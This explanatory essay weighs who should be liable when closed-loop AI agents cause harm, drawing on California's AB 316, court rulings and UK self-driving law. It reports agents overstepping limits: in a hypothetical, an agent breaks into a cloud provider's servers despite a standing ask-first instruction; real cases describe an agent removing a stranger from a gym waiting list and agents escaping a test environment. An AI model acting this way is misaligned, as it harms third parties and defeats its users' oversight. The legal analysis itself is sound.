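# When closed-loop autonomy should change who is accountable for AI-caused harm

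## What a closed loop is, who is involved and how liability works

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps. It plans the steps, chooses among alternatives and acts by searching the web, editing files, filling in forms or sending messages. Most agents now combine a large language model, which does the planning, with tools, mostly ordinary programs, that carry out the actions the model selects. An agent works in a closed loop when it observes the effects of its actions and uses what it observes to choose its next action. Coding and personal assistants already work this way, sometimes with nobody watching.

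When such an agent causes harm, it cannot bear the loss itself, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The loss must fall on the company that trained the model or built the agent, the organisation that deployed it, the person who gave it the task or, if none of them has to pay, the victim. Lawyers disagree about whether the agent's capacity to correct its own course should change who bears the loss. Some think it should not. Others think that whoever controls the system should be liable, that the maker should pay without proof of fault, or that each party should answer only for its own carelessness.

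### Open and closed loops

The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control engineering, where the standard example is home heating. A heater on a timer runs an open loop. It comes on at six and goes off at eight whatever the room's temperature, so on a mild morning it overheats the house. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the one the householder has set, and switching the heater on or off to reduce the difference, which engineers call the error. Cruise control works the same way. It measures the car's speed and opens the throttle when the speed drops, whereas a car with its throttle locked would slow down on every hill.

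FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, defines feedback more generally, as two or more systems influencing each other. The whole is closed loop when the connections form a cycle, and open loop when something breaks the cycle. Feedback makes a system more robust, because measuring and correcting lets it keep working as intended under conditions its designer did not know in advance. But badly designed feedback can make a system unstable, and errors in the sensor affect the behaviour of the whole, as when a thermostat fixed above a radiator turns the heating off while the rest of the house is cold.

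An agent's loop has the same form as a thermostat's, but the agent can correct an error in any way its tools permit, which gives it far more options than switching something on or off.

### The agent's cycle

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes open-loop agents, which receive a single initial observation, o₀, and then execute a fixed sequence of actions. Each action aₜ depends only on that first observation, which the survey writes as π(aₜ | o₀), where π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. HuggingGPT, an early open-loop system, planned all its tasks from the user's request and did not revise the plan as results came in. A closed-loop agent chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far, π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ), so its tenth action may depend on the result of its ninth.

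Suppose a user gives an agent the goal of booking a restaurant table for four on Friday at seven. The agent plans (open the restaurant's site, choose the time, enter the name) and acts by submitting the form. It then observes the resulting page, which shows no tables at seven. It evaluates this against the goal, finds that it still has no booking, and revises its action, perhaps by trying half past seven. A human assistant would do much the same, but the agent's evaluation only checks whether it has a table. Booking for half past seven would pass that check, and so would booking another restaurant or finding a way to cancel somebody else's reservation. The loop itself doesn't determine which of these are acceptable, so the user's instructions, the model's training or some technical barrier has to rule out the cancellation.

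The evaluation also makes this a closed loop in the strict sense. A commenter on the forum post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that feeding a language model's output back to it as input is not enough to make a closed-loop system. Something must also judge the output against an objective and feed that judgement back.

The loop runs through the software around the model, not inside the model itself, which matters when companies later dispute who built what. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the model on its own as open-loop, since it only takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, controls what the model sees at each step and returns the results of its actions to it. The model can correct itself only through the path the harness provides, and a different harness around the same model makes a different controller.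 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, packages its own loop so that other firms can embed it in their applications and set the tools, permissions and spending limits themselves. When one company trains the model and another configures the harness, neither has alone made the system that corrects itself.

### Four kinds of feedback

People say agents "learn from their mistakes" to describe different processes. The simplest is retrying within a task, as in the restaurant example, where the agent meets an obstacle and tries another route but doesn't carry the adjustment beyond that task.

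When an agent checks its own work, it looks for errors that nobody has reported and that have not blocked its progress. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* gives the example of a request for a "like" button. Claude reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and returns something that appears to work. Users can write checks into a file so that the agent verifies more of the work itself. These checks are easier for the agent to apply the more quantitative they are. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends having a second agent review the work, because its fresh context makes it less biased than the first.

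Memory carries information from one task to the next. If an agent notes on Monday that a website rejects bookings without a telephone number, it will enter the number on Tuesday. The agent behaves differently even though nobody has altered the model. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives this as a reason why a system can look open at one level of description but be closed at another. The paper adds that closure is a matter of degree, which depends on how much information returns to the system and how extensively the system uses it.

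Retraining after release changes the model, and so may change its behaviour for everyone who uses it. Another commenter on the same post sketches how this might work for a chatbot. The system would break finished conversations into separate factual claims, send other agents to research the right answers, and train the model on the results. The commenter also notes that if the research step accepts a falsehood, that falsehood will become firmly fixed in the retrained model, and the same step will filter the correction out of later training data. This is one person's design, not a product in use, but it shows why an error in retraining can last longer and spread further than an error in a single task.

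### Autonomy without good correction

Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. It varies independently of how well the system notices and repairs its errors.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, rank systems on five levels by what they have authority to decide, from a fixed control law up to a system that redesigns its own control structure and objectives while running. A system near the top may still decide badly. They find that greater agency introduces delays, switching and structural changes that the designer must constrain.

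In an episode from early 2026, an agent had wide authority but poor correction. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had set up OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to email him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his iMessage account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). Whatever feedback the agent was receiving did not stop it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines a general form of the problem, in which an agent repeats model and tool calls endlessly because no limit on turns, time, retries or spending covers the feedback path. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) finds "significant deficiencies" in existing agents' ability to revise what they are doing.

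The "like" button is the opposite case. The agent tests its own edit, and a person inspects the result and writes the next prompt, so the correction may be very good even though the agent has little autonomy. The same checks can run with hardly any supervision. One of Anthropic's sample prompts instructs Claude to check a channel for bug reports every hour, continue until it has dealt with each one, and have a judge review three competing fixes. A legal rule based on autonomy alone would put that arrangement in the same class as Boyd's assistant.

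### The parties

Between March and May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company staff to discuss who should be responsible for what AI agents do. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records their discussions. It describes the parties involved more fully than most treatments do, but makes no specific policy recommendations. The participants, who included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, did not speak for their institutions.

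The developer trains the model or builds the agent. Often one company, the model developer, supplies the language model and another, the system provider, turns it into a working agent. Other firms may supply the tools the agent calls or the platform on which the system provider builds. The deployer is an organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes or for its customers. The user gives the agent its task. A third party is someone the agent harms who had no agreement about the agent with any of the others.

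IMDA treats the roles as archetypes, and one organisation may fill several. A company that trains a model and sells an assistant built on it is both model developer and system provider, and a bank that builds its own agent in-house is both system provider and deployer. Open models complicate this further, because a developer that serves its model over the internet can cut off a customer who misuses it, but cannot do the same to someone who has downloaded a copy. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* raises the question of which of the companies involved should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud provider's machines and harms another company.

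### Alice's assistant

IMDA's group tested its ideas on an invented case, which is useful because nobody in it behaves with obvious recklessness.

Company Y offers the public a personal assistant that operates a computer. The model reads a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking a certain point, and another supplier's tool carries it out. In its terms of use, Y allows everyday activities such as booking restaurants, forbids illegal ones, and warns that the agent may take unexpected actions, for which the user remains responsible.

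Alice uses the assistant for everyday errands. She gives it access, through a secure link, to a document containing her name, telephone number and credit card details, with a payment limit. Cloud provider Z stores the document. With every new task, Alice tells the assistant to ask her permission before handling anything sensitive or taking any high-impact action, such as opening sensitive data or making a purchase, unless she has explicitly told it otherwise.

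One day she tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class. Booking opens at midnight, but Z's service is down for maintenance then, as its service agreement permits, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get the data, even though Z had taken the cybersecurity measures standard in its industry. The break-in prolongs Z's outage, costs Z money and exposes other customers' documents to the public. Some of the people whose details leak later lose money to identity thieves.

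The trace, the record of what the agent was told, observed and did, includes the model's stated reasoning (also called chain of thought), which is the text it produced as an account of its thinking. In that text, the agent classed the break-in as a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice. Its stated reasons for going ahead were that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full. IMDA cautions that such text is not a reliable record of the process that produced the action, but here it is the most direct evidence anyone has. Z and the people whose data leaked now seek compensation.

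An open-loop program given the same errand would have failed at midnight, and Alice would have missed her class. The closed-loop system instead revised its approach after the outage, which led to the break-in. Only one of the four kinds of feedback, retrying within a task, is needed to explain what happened. Nobody had retrained the model since its release, on the facts given, and memory of earlier errands played no part.

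### The Australian fitness class

Three months after IMDA's paper appeared, something similar reportedly happened in Australia. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, and the agent found a security flaw that let it book him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that the booking system let customers cancel each other's reservations, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. Bonk's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) identified the software as OpenClaw, the assistant that had flooded Boyd's contacts.

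The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government agency responsible for cybersecurity, published a notice about the incident on 11 August. The notice relays an ABC News report from the day before, so it is not independent confirmation (ASD, 2026), and Axios's article on liability still says the agent "allegedly" hacked the system. According to ASD, the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. The agency classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal objective through a shortcut its user did not intend.

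Only a place in a gym class was at stake, far less than in Alice's case, where people lost money. If the man knew how the agent had handled his first request when he made the second, he had a warning that Alice never had. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he had told the agent to ask first, as Alice did every time.

### The legal terms

Contracts ordinarily bind only the people or companies that made them. Y's terms of use may govern what Alice can claim from Y, but they cannot take away the claims of strangers whose data leaked, and those strangers cannot enforce Y's promises to Alice. Third parties therefore depend mainly on tort law, which deals with civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

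The usual claim there is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard it required, and that this failure caused the loss. The loss must also not be too remote, which depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have foreseen that type of harm.

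Under strict liability, a person can be liable without having been careless. The classic English example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine. A landowner who brings something dangerous and out of the ordinary onto the land is liable for its escape, however careful the landowner was. Product liability similarly makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The injured person must prove the defect, but not that anyone was careless in making the product. How far product liability covers software depends on the country. Singapore's present rules do not cover losses arising from AI, while the European Union's new directive applies to AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

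Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed, as an employer is liable for an employee who injures someone in the course of the job. The employer can be liable without having been careless, but only if the employee committed a wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so the doctrine can apply to it only by analogy or through new legislation.

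When several parties share responsibility for a loss, apportionment divides that responsibility among them, usually in percentages. If a court finds one defendant 60 per cent responsible for a $100,000 loss, another 20 per cent, and the claimant, who was also careless, 20 per cent, the claimant recovers $80,000. In some systems the claimant may collect the full $80,000 from either defendant, who must then pursue the other for its share. This matters a great deal to the claimant if one of the defendants is insolvent or abroad.

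All these rules concern liability, meaning who has to pay. Accountability is the obligation to explain what happened and answer for it, and IMDA's paper treats it as the broader of the two. A company can face one without the other. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that more than a dozen American state attorneys general then asked the company to preserve its documents about the incident. That request concerns OpenAI's duty to explain what happened, and it was made without any finding that OpenAI owed anyone money. A company can also settle a strict-liability claim and compensate the victim in full without ever explaining why its agent did what it did.

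## The view that autonomy should change nothing

The simplest approach is to treat an AI agent as the law already treats machinery. The people who build it or act through it are responsible for the harm it does, even if it arrived at the harmful action on its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a staff analysis of a bill on AI defences, argues that AI systems are tools that people use and that affect other people. It concludes that a court need only ask which people or companies should be responsible, whether or not the tool works autonomously.

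On this view, the maker of an agent that corrects itself well should get no special treatment. Good self-correction may still help the maker in court as evidence of careful design, as good brakes help a carmaker, but it doesn't create another party to share the blame. The analysis cites Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, who argued in 1996 that a "law of cyberspace" would be no more useful than a "law of the horse", because general principles can handle most of the problems a new technology brings.

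### Why the agent cannot take the blame

A judgment against software would achieve nothing. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to California's governor, points out that AI has no liability insurance and no bank account. If companies could blame the agent, injured people would recover nothing and developers would have less reason to be careful. Although a closed-loop agent responds to feedback, it does not observe a judgment that arrives two years after the event, while the people who can retrain the model, narrow its permissions or withdraw it do.

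Supporters of the view also distrust talk of AI "going rogue", because it presents as an accident something the company designed and advertised. A firm that advertises its agent's ability to get past obstacles can hardly claim to be surprised when the agent does so. As an example of the language the institute fears, its letter cites the company Glimpse AI's response to a researcher who complained that its chatbot had urged suicide on a user who had identified as a child. The company declined to act, and described moderation as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts".

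The charge that companies use "rogue AI" as an excuse is so far mostly a prediction. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* reports that some AI developers have tried using autonomy as a legal defence. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with it, and the Assembly analysis called it a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California.

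Another argument is that those who benefit from AI must accept its risks, as CITED, a Californian group that campaigns on technology and democracy, told the Senate committee. An airline that replaces call-centre staff with a chatbot saves their wages. If it could also disown the chatbot's mistakes, it would keep the savings and leave passengers to bear the losses. The argument is strong against such a company, but weaker against a consumer who saves ten minutes on an errand while the company that sold the agent earns money from every customer. IMDA's group thought the spread of benefits along the chain might be relevant to who should carry unforeseeable losses, but left the matter for further study.

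### California's AB 316

California turned part of this view into law in 2025 with AB 316, which added one short section to the state's Civil Code. AGORA's *California AB 316* reproduces the text.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no autonomy threshold, so it covers both a chatbot that answers one question and an agent that works unattended for a week. Nothing later in the section distinguishes between them.

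Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers the model developer, a system provider that adapts someone else's model, the deployer and the user, including consumers, but not bystanders. If the people whose data leaked in Alice's case sued the cloud provider Z, Z could apparently still argue that somebody else's agent broke in, because Z had not developed, modified or used that agent.

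Subdivision (c) preserves any other affirmative defence (a reason why the defendant should not be liable even if the plaintiff's allegations are true), including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. It also preserves evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Given the ban in subdivision (b), that phrase can hardly include the agent, so a jury presumably could not assign the agent 30 per cent of the blame and reduce the damages to match.

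The trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the earlier version of the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an automated system behaved. In response, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The Children's Advocacy Institute says the amendments removed the opposition.

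The remaining prohibition is narrow. If a booking agent breaks into a server, its developer may not argue in defense that the agent did this by itself. The developer may still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen a break-in by a booking agent, or that the deployer had switched off a safeguard. The foreseeability defense is very close to the prohibited one, because the most likely reason nobody foresaw the break-in is that the agent came up with it. An analysis by the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, written before the amendment, described the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably as one the bill sought to rule out, but the enacted text allows evidence about foreseeability. Courts will have to distinguish the two defenses, and defendants have a strong incentive to present the prohibited one as an argument about foreseeability.

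AB 316 does not choose among developer, deployer and user either. The Senate committee stressed that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, complained that it skipped the debate about when plaintiffs may sue and went straight to what defendants may not say. That description is fair, and CITED, which supported the bill, accepted much of it. CITED wrote that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove, and that California ought to go further. The statute rules out a defense that would leave nobody responsible, but it still allows developers and users to blame each other.

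### Two rulings about statements

Both legislative committees pointed to a Canadian case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares, which ruled this out. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the refund within a week, but did not get it. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

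The Senate committee, quoting the BBC, attributes to Air Canada the argument that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. But according to the tribunal's decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate entity. The argument as recorded would apply equally to a human employee, so the best-known example of a company blaming its AI is partly the tribunal's interpretation.

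Rivers rejected the argument. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, including both static pages and the chatbot. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Air Canada lost because Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had given the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. A company that could show thorough testing might have done better.

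Munich Regional Court I (2026) reached a similar result without considering carelessness. Its 28 May ruling concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. When someone typed in a Munich publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, though none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

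The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and prohibited Google from repeating most of the allegations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The German rule it applied does not require fault. But the publishers had asked only for an order to stop, so the court did not decide whether Google would owe damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

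The court reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence how it worked. It also observed that limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would leave a gap in the publishers' protection, because they could not sue the websites, which had never made the statement. This concern about a gap has much in common with AB 316. The court's point about influence is an argument from control, which fits less well where several companies and a user each set part of an agent's behaviour.

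Google also argued that machine learning had since revised the overview, and later versions did warn readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court granted the order anyway. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the German law firm SKW Schwarz, the court considered the AI a black box that might generate similar content again.

In Munich, the AI's independence from its sources counted against Google because it helped to make the output Google's own. If the overview had only displayed what other websites said, the more lenient rules for search engines might have applied. Four days later, Berlin's Regional Court II declined to treat overviews that mentioned branded perfumes alongside cheaper imitations as Google's own use of the trade marks. SKW Schwarz notes that those overviews largely reflected the search results. Trade-mark law applies a different test,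 but the contrast is awkward for anyone who holds that autonomy changes nothing.

Both *Moffatt* and the Munich case concern statements, and extending them to actions is harder than it may appear. Statements on a company's website are the company's own, and in each case the defendant had published the words itself. Nothing about a break-in at Z's servers shows in the same way whether it was Alice's act or Company Y's. A German copyright judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, comes closer to that question. The judgment holds the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they control the act. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt is not enough.

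### Agents and employees

Agency law offers a way to attribute an AI system's acts. It governs what happens when one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to deal with third parties. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them as such. A company answers for inaccuracies by the writers it hires, and must honour contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If using software freed it from these obligations, it would have a reason beyond lower cost to replace its writers, lawyers and doctors with machines. Schneier accepts that liability could be devastating for Google's AI Overviews, which tests found to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but thinks users would gain if it forced Google to improve them.

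Unlike the bare claim that an agent is a tool, this version makes the deployer pay. But it is subject to the limits of agency law. An employer is vicariously liable only for wrongs committed in the course of the job, and the Assembly analysis raises the question of whether owners of rogue AI will argue that it acted outside the scope of its duties. A company could not argue this about a tool, which has no duties, but it can once the law treats software like an employee. The argument restates the autonomy excuse in older legal terms. AB 316 might bar it too, though the text does not mention scope of authority. IMDA's group explored agency only briefly before turning to contract and negligence.

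The Children's Advocacy Institute prefers to compare AI with a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. The comparison avoids giving software duties of its own, but it does not help against a careful owner, because the owner in the example is negligent.

The view works best when software does what someone told it to do. The law can then "look through" the agent to the person who gave the instructions, IMDA notes. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, applied this method to a conventional program. After a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials, a market maker's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Whether the exchange could have the trades reversed depended on whether the market maker had known of the mistake. The majority examined what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge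 and upheld the trades. It could use this method because the program was deterministic and followed rules the programmer had fixed in advance. An agent that meets an obstacle and revises its plan may do something that neither its programmer nor its user considered. IMDA's group left open whether the same method could apply to such an agent.

### The toolmaker's version

The premise that AI is a tool can also favour the companies that make it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, wants to enforce existing laws against illegal conduct that involves AI "no differently than when it does not" (quoted in Shadow AI Watch, 2026). In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC would act against deceptive AI claims and AI-facilitated fraud but should not become an overarching regulator of the technology (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC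 Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

Under Ferguson, the FTC also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes the decision's remark that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses". That reasoning protects the toolmaker and leaves responsibility with the user who commits the fraud. California's legislators also started from the premise that AI is a tool, but they wanted to stop companies escaping liability. Both positions are consistent with that premise, because calling an agent a tool rules out blaming it but doesn't settle which person or company to blame.

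### A careful user and a poor one

Alice's case is hard for the view that whoever acts through an agent should answer for what it does. Her standing instruction to ask first did not prevent the break-in. Someone who uses a drill carefully removes most of the danger they can control, but a closed-loop agent treats a precaution as one more input, which it may weigh against its goal and set aside. Alice could have watched the agent constantly, but IMDA's group recognised that this would be a heavy burden, particularly as agents take on more tasks.

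Taken strictly, the view makes Alice liable without fault, simply because she set the agent to work. Defenders of liability without fault usually want to impose it on manufacturers, not on their customers. A more moderate version, like AB 316, stops her from blaming the agent but lets her show that she was careful. This seems fairer. But the ordinary law of negligence is then what protects Alice, and treating the agent as an instrument only removes one defence.

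Companies can also push responsibility onto users without mentioning autonomy at all. Company Y's disclaimer does this, applying the view that autonomy should change nothing in a way that benefits Y. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain relied on such disclaimers, consumers would end up bearing the burden. A business can similarly shift responsibility onto an employee by naming them as supervisor when they have no real chance to intervene. AB 316 does not address either practice.

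If a court found Alice liable for carelessness but she had no savings, an order against her would be worth no more to the people whose data leaked than an order against the software. The Children's Advocacy Institute objects to blaming software because software has no money. The comparison with employment also fails here. Vicarious liability helps victims partly because employers usually have more money than their employees, but when a consumer uses a commercial agent, the person in the employer's position may be the poorest party involved. Joint and several liability, which the Assembly analysis mentions, would let the victims collect the whole sum from Y or the model developer, but only if that company were also responsible, and calling the agent a tool does not establish that the company is responsible.

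### The verdict on Alice's case

If the break-in had happened in California, Alice, Y and the model developer could not have defended themselves by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Z and the people whose data leaked would still have had to prove that one of the three had been careless. Alice probably was not careless, but Y may have been, depending on how thoroughly it had tested whether the agent followed instructions and avoided illegal actions.

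Under the strict version of the view, Alice would pay for everything. Schneier's version would put the loss on the deployer, but it is not clear who that is. IMDA's group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer because she helped set the agent's goals and limits, but kept her as a user. The group also thought it possible that everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. If they had, the moderate version would leave Z and the other victims with their losses, even though nobody is allowed to blame the machine.

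## The view that liability should follow control, as in automated-vehicle law

Calling an agent a tool does not settle who should pay for the harm it causes. Under the control view, whoever was running the loop when the harm occurred is responsible. A person who watches the results and chooses each next action is responsible for those actions. Once the system does both and the person no longer has to supervise it, responsibility passes to the company that supplies or operates the system. Self-correction matters here only because it can let the system make a decision that a person would otherwise make. For example, a user who approves each step as an agent retries a failed booking remains responsible, but not if the agent retries overnight without needing approval.

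The case for tying liability to control rests partly on fairness, since a passenger who cannot brake should not be held liable for a failure to brake. It also rests on prevention, since fining the passenger does nothing to improve the software, while the company that controls it can change it before the next journey. Legislators have worked out the idea in most detail for road traffic, because self-driving cars forced them to decide who counts as the driver.

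### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Each level describes how a feature divides the driving between system and person within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
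| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and corrects the system |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and brings itself to safety if something fails | Nothing, within the domain |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

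At Level 3, the person stops watching the road but remains the fallback, who must take over when the system cannot handle a situation. The system does not become its own fallback until Level 4. This makes Level 3 awkward, because someone who has been reading may have to take the wheel within seconds. Whether people can do this well is a separate question, and doubtful.

Even systems near the bottom of the scale use closed loops. Adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature on sale since the 1990s, measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts the speed, but the driver still has to supervise it and remains responsible. On the control view, then, responsibility shifts when the person is allowed to stop supervising, and closing the loop is not enough to shift it.

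### Britain's scheme, step by step

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State must authorise a vehicle before anyone may use it as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Act doesn't use numbered levels of automation, but a Level 2 system fails this test however well it drives, because a person must monitor it. Ministers must write the Act's safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

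The authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test. For example, a car might pass on motorways but fail in towns. It sets out how to turn the self-driving feature on and off, and whether the feature needs a person in the driving seat.

Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the test. In its guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government expects this to be the software's developer or the vehicle's manufacturer. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and a public register names it. Anyone can therefore find out before an accident which company is responsible for the software, whereas with AI agents this is often the first thing the parties would dispute.

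Some vehicles will still need a person in the seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, who can take control but isn't controlling the vehicle while the feature is on. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), provides that the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the car runs a red light while she reads a book, she has not broken the law. The immunity doesn't extend to her own condition or qualifications, so it doesn't protect her if she is drunk. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a feature she has tampered with to make it work outside its authorised area. In a criminal trial she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, which will usually depend on the car's records.

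The immunity ends through a transition demand, a signal from the car that the user must take control within a set period. Anyone who might legally be in the seat, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the signal and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely until the period ends, then signal again and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

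Once the period has ended, the user is responsible for the driving even if she never touched the wheel. But she keeps her immunity if the harm results from the car not dealing safely with her failure to respond. If she does take over, she also keeps it for any offence that results from something the car did earlier, provided she has driven carefully and competently since taking over. For example, if the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and she takes the wheel, she commits no offence by driving against the traffic as long as she gets out of the street as a careful driver would.

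Other vehicles will travel with nobody in the driving seat. A licensed operator must oversee each journey and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator may be the same company as the self-driving entity or a different one. According to the guidance, passengers are not responsible for how the vehicle behaves. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle that nobody is in a position to control unless its self-driving feature is authorised and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. In the terms used for AI agents, the self-driving entity corresponds to the developer and the operator to the deployer.

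When an authorised car commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State gains grounds to vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation, but the user's immunity does not make the company guilty of the offence in her place. The threat to its authorisation may worry a manufacturer more than a speeding fine would. The immunity covers only criminal law, so a cyclist injured by the car would need to seek compensation under a different statute.

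### The insurer pays first

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable for the damage when a vehicle on the government's list causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person has to show that the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover what it has paid from anyone else who was liable to the injured person, such as the manufacturer.

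Suppose a cyclist suffers a £100,000 loss. The insurer pays the cyclist first and then sues the manufacturer over the software. If the cyclist was 25 per cent to blame, the insurer pays £75,000 instead. To make that reduction, a court has to weigh the cyclist's fault against somebody else's. A car cannot be at fault, so the Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault.

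Owners keep some duties. If an owner fails to install an update he knows is critical for safety, and the car injures a stranger as a result, the insurer must still pay the stranger but can recover the money from the owner if the policy allows it. A person in charge who negligently lets the car drive itself when that was inappropriate cannot claim for her own injuries if the accident was wholly due to that decision.

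British automated-vehicle law only partly supports the view that liability should follow control. It uses control to decide who is to blame, but it makes the insurer compensate the victim even though the insurer had no control over the vehicle. Control affects who bears the cost only when the insurer tries to recover what it paid.

### What is in force

The insurer's duty to pay compensation came into force first, on 21 April 2021. In June 2026, the official text of the 2024 Act still listed all the provisions on authorisation, self-driving entities, licensed operators and the user-in-charge as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The government intends to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

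The immunity that writers on AI liability most often cite has not yet protected anyone, because no minister can authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), for consultation in June 2026. The consultation on its ten principles closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

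Permits for driverless passenger services became available earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that this part of the Act took effect on 15 May 2026, apart from its civil sanctions and some procedural provisions. This part allows pilots with vehicles listed under the 2018 Act. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) reports that officials review the company's safety case and its ability to run the service, then test the vehicle on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Once the service is running, the operator must notify them of collisions and traffic infractions within 24 hours.

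Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service in September 2026 with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). According to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026), the cars hold private-hire licences, which require a human driver, and the driverless permits were going unused. Under the government's guidance, a driver who supervises a trial vehicle is as responsible for it as any other driver would be, even though the software may do nearly all the driving.

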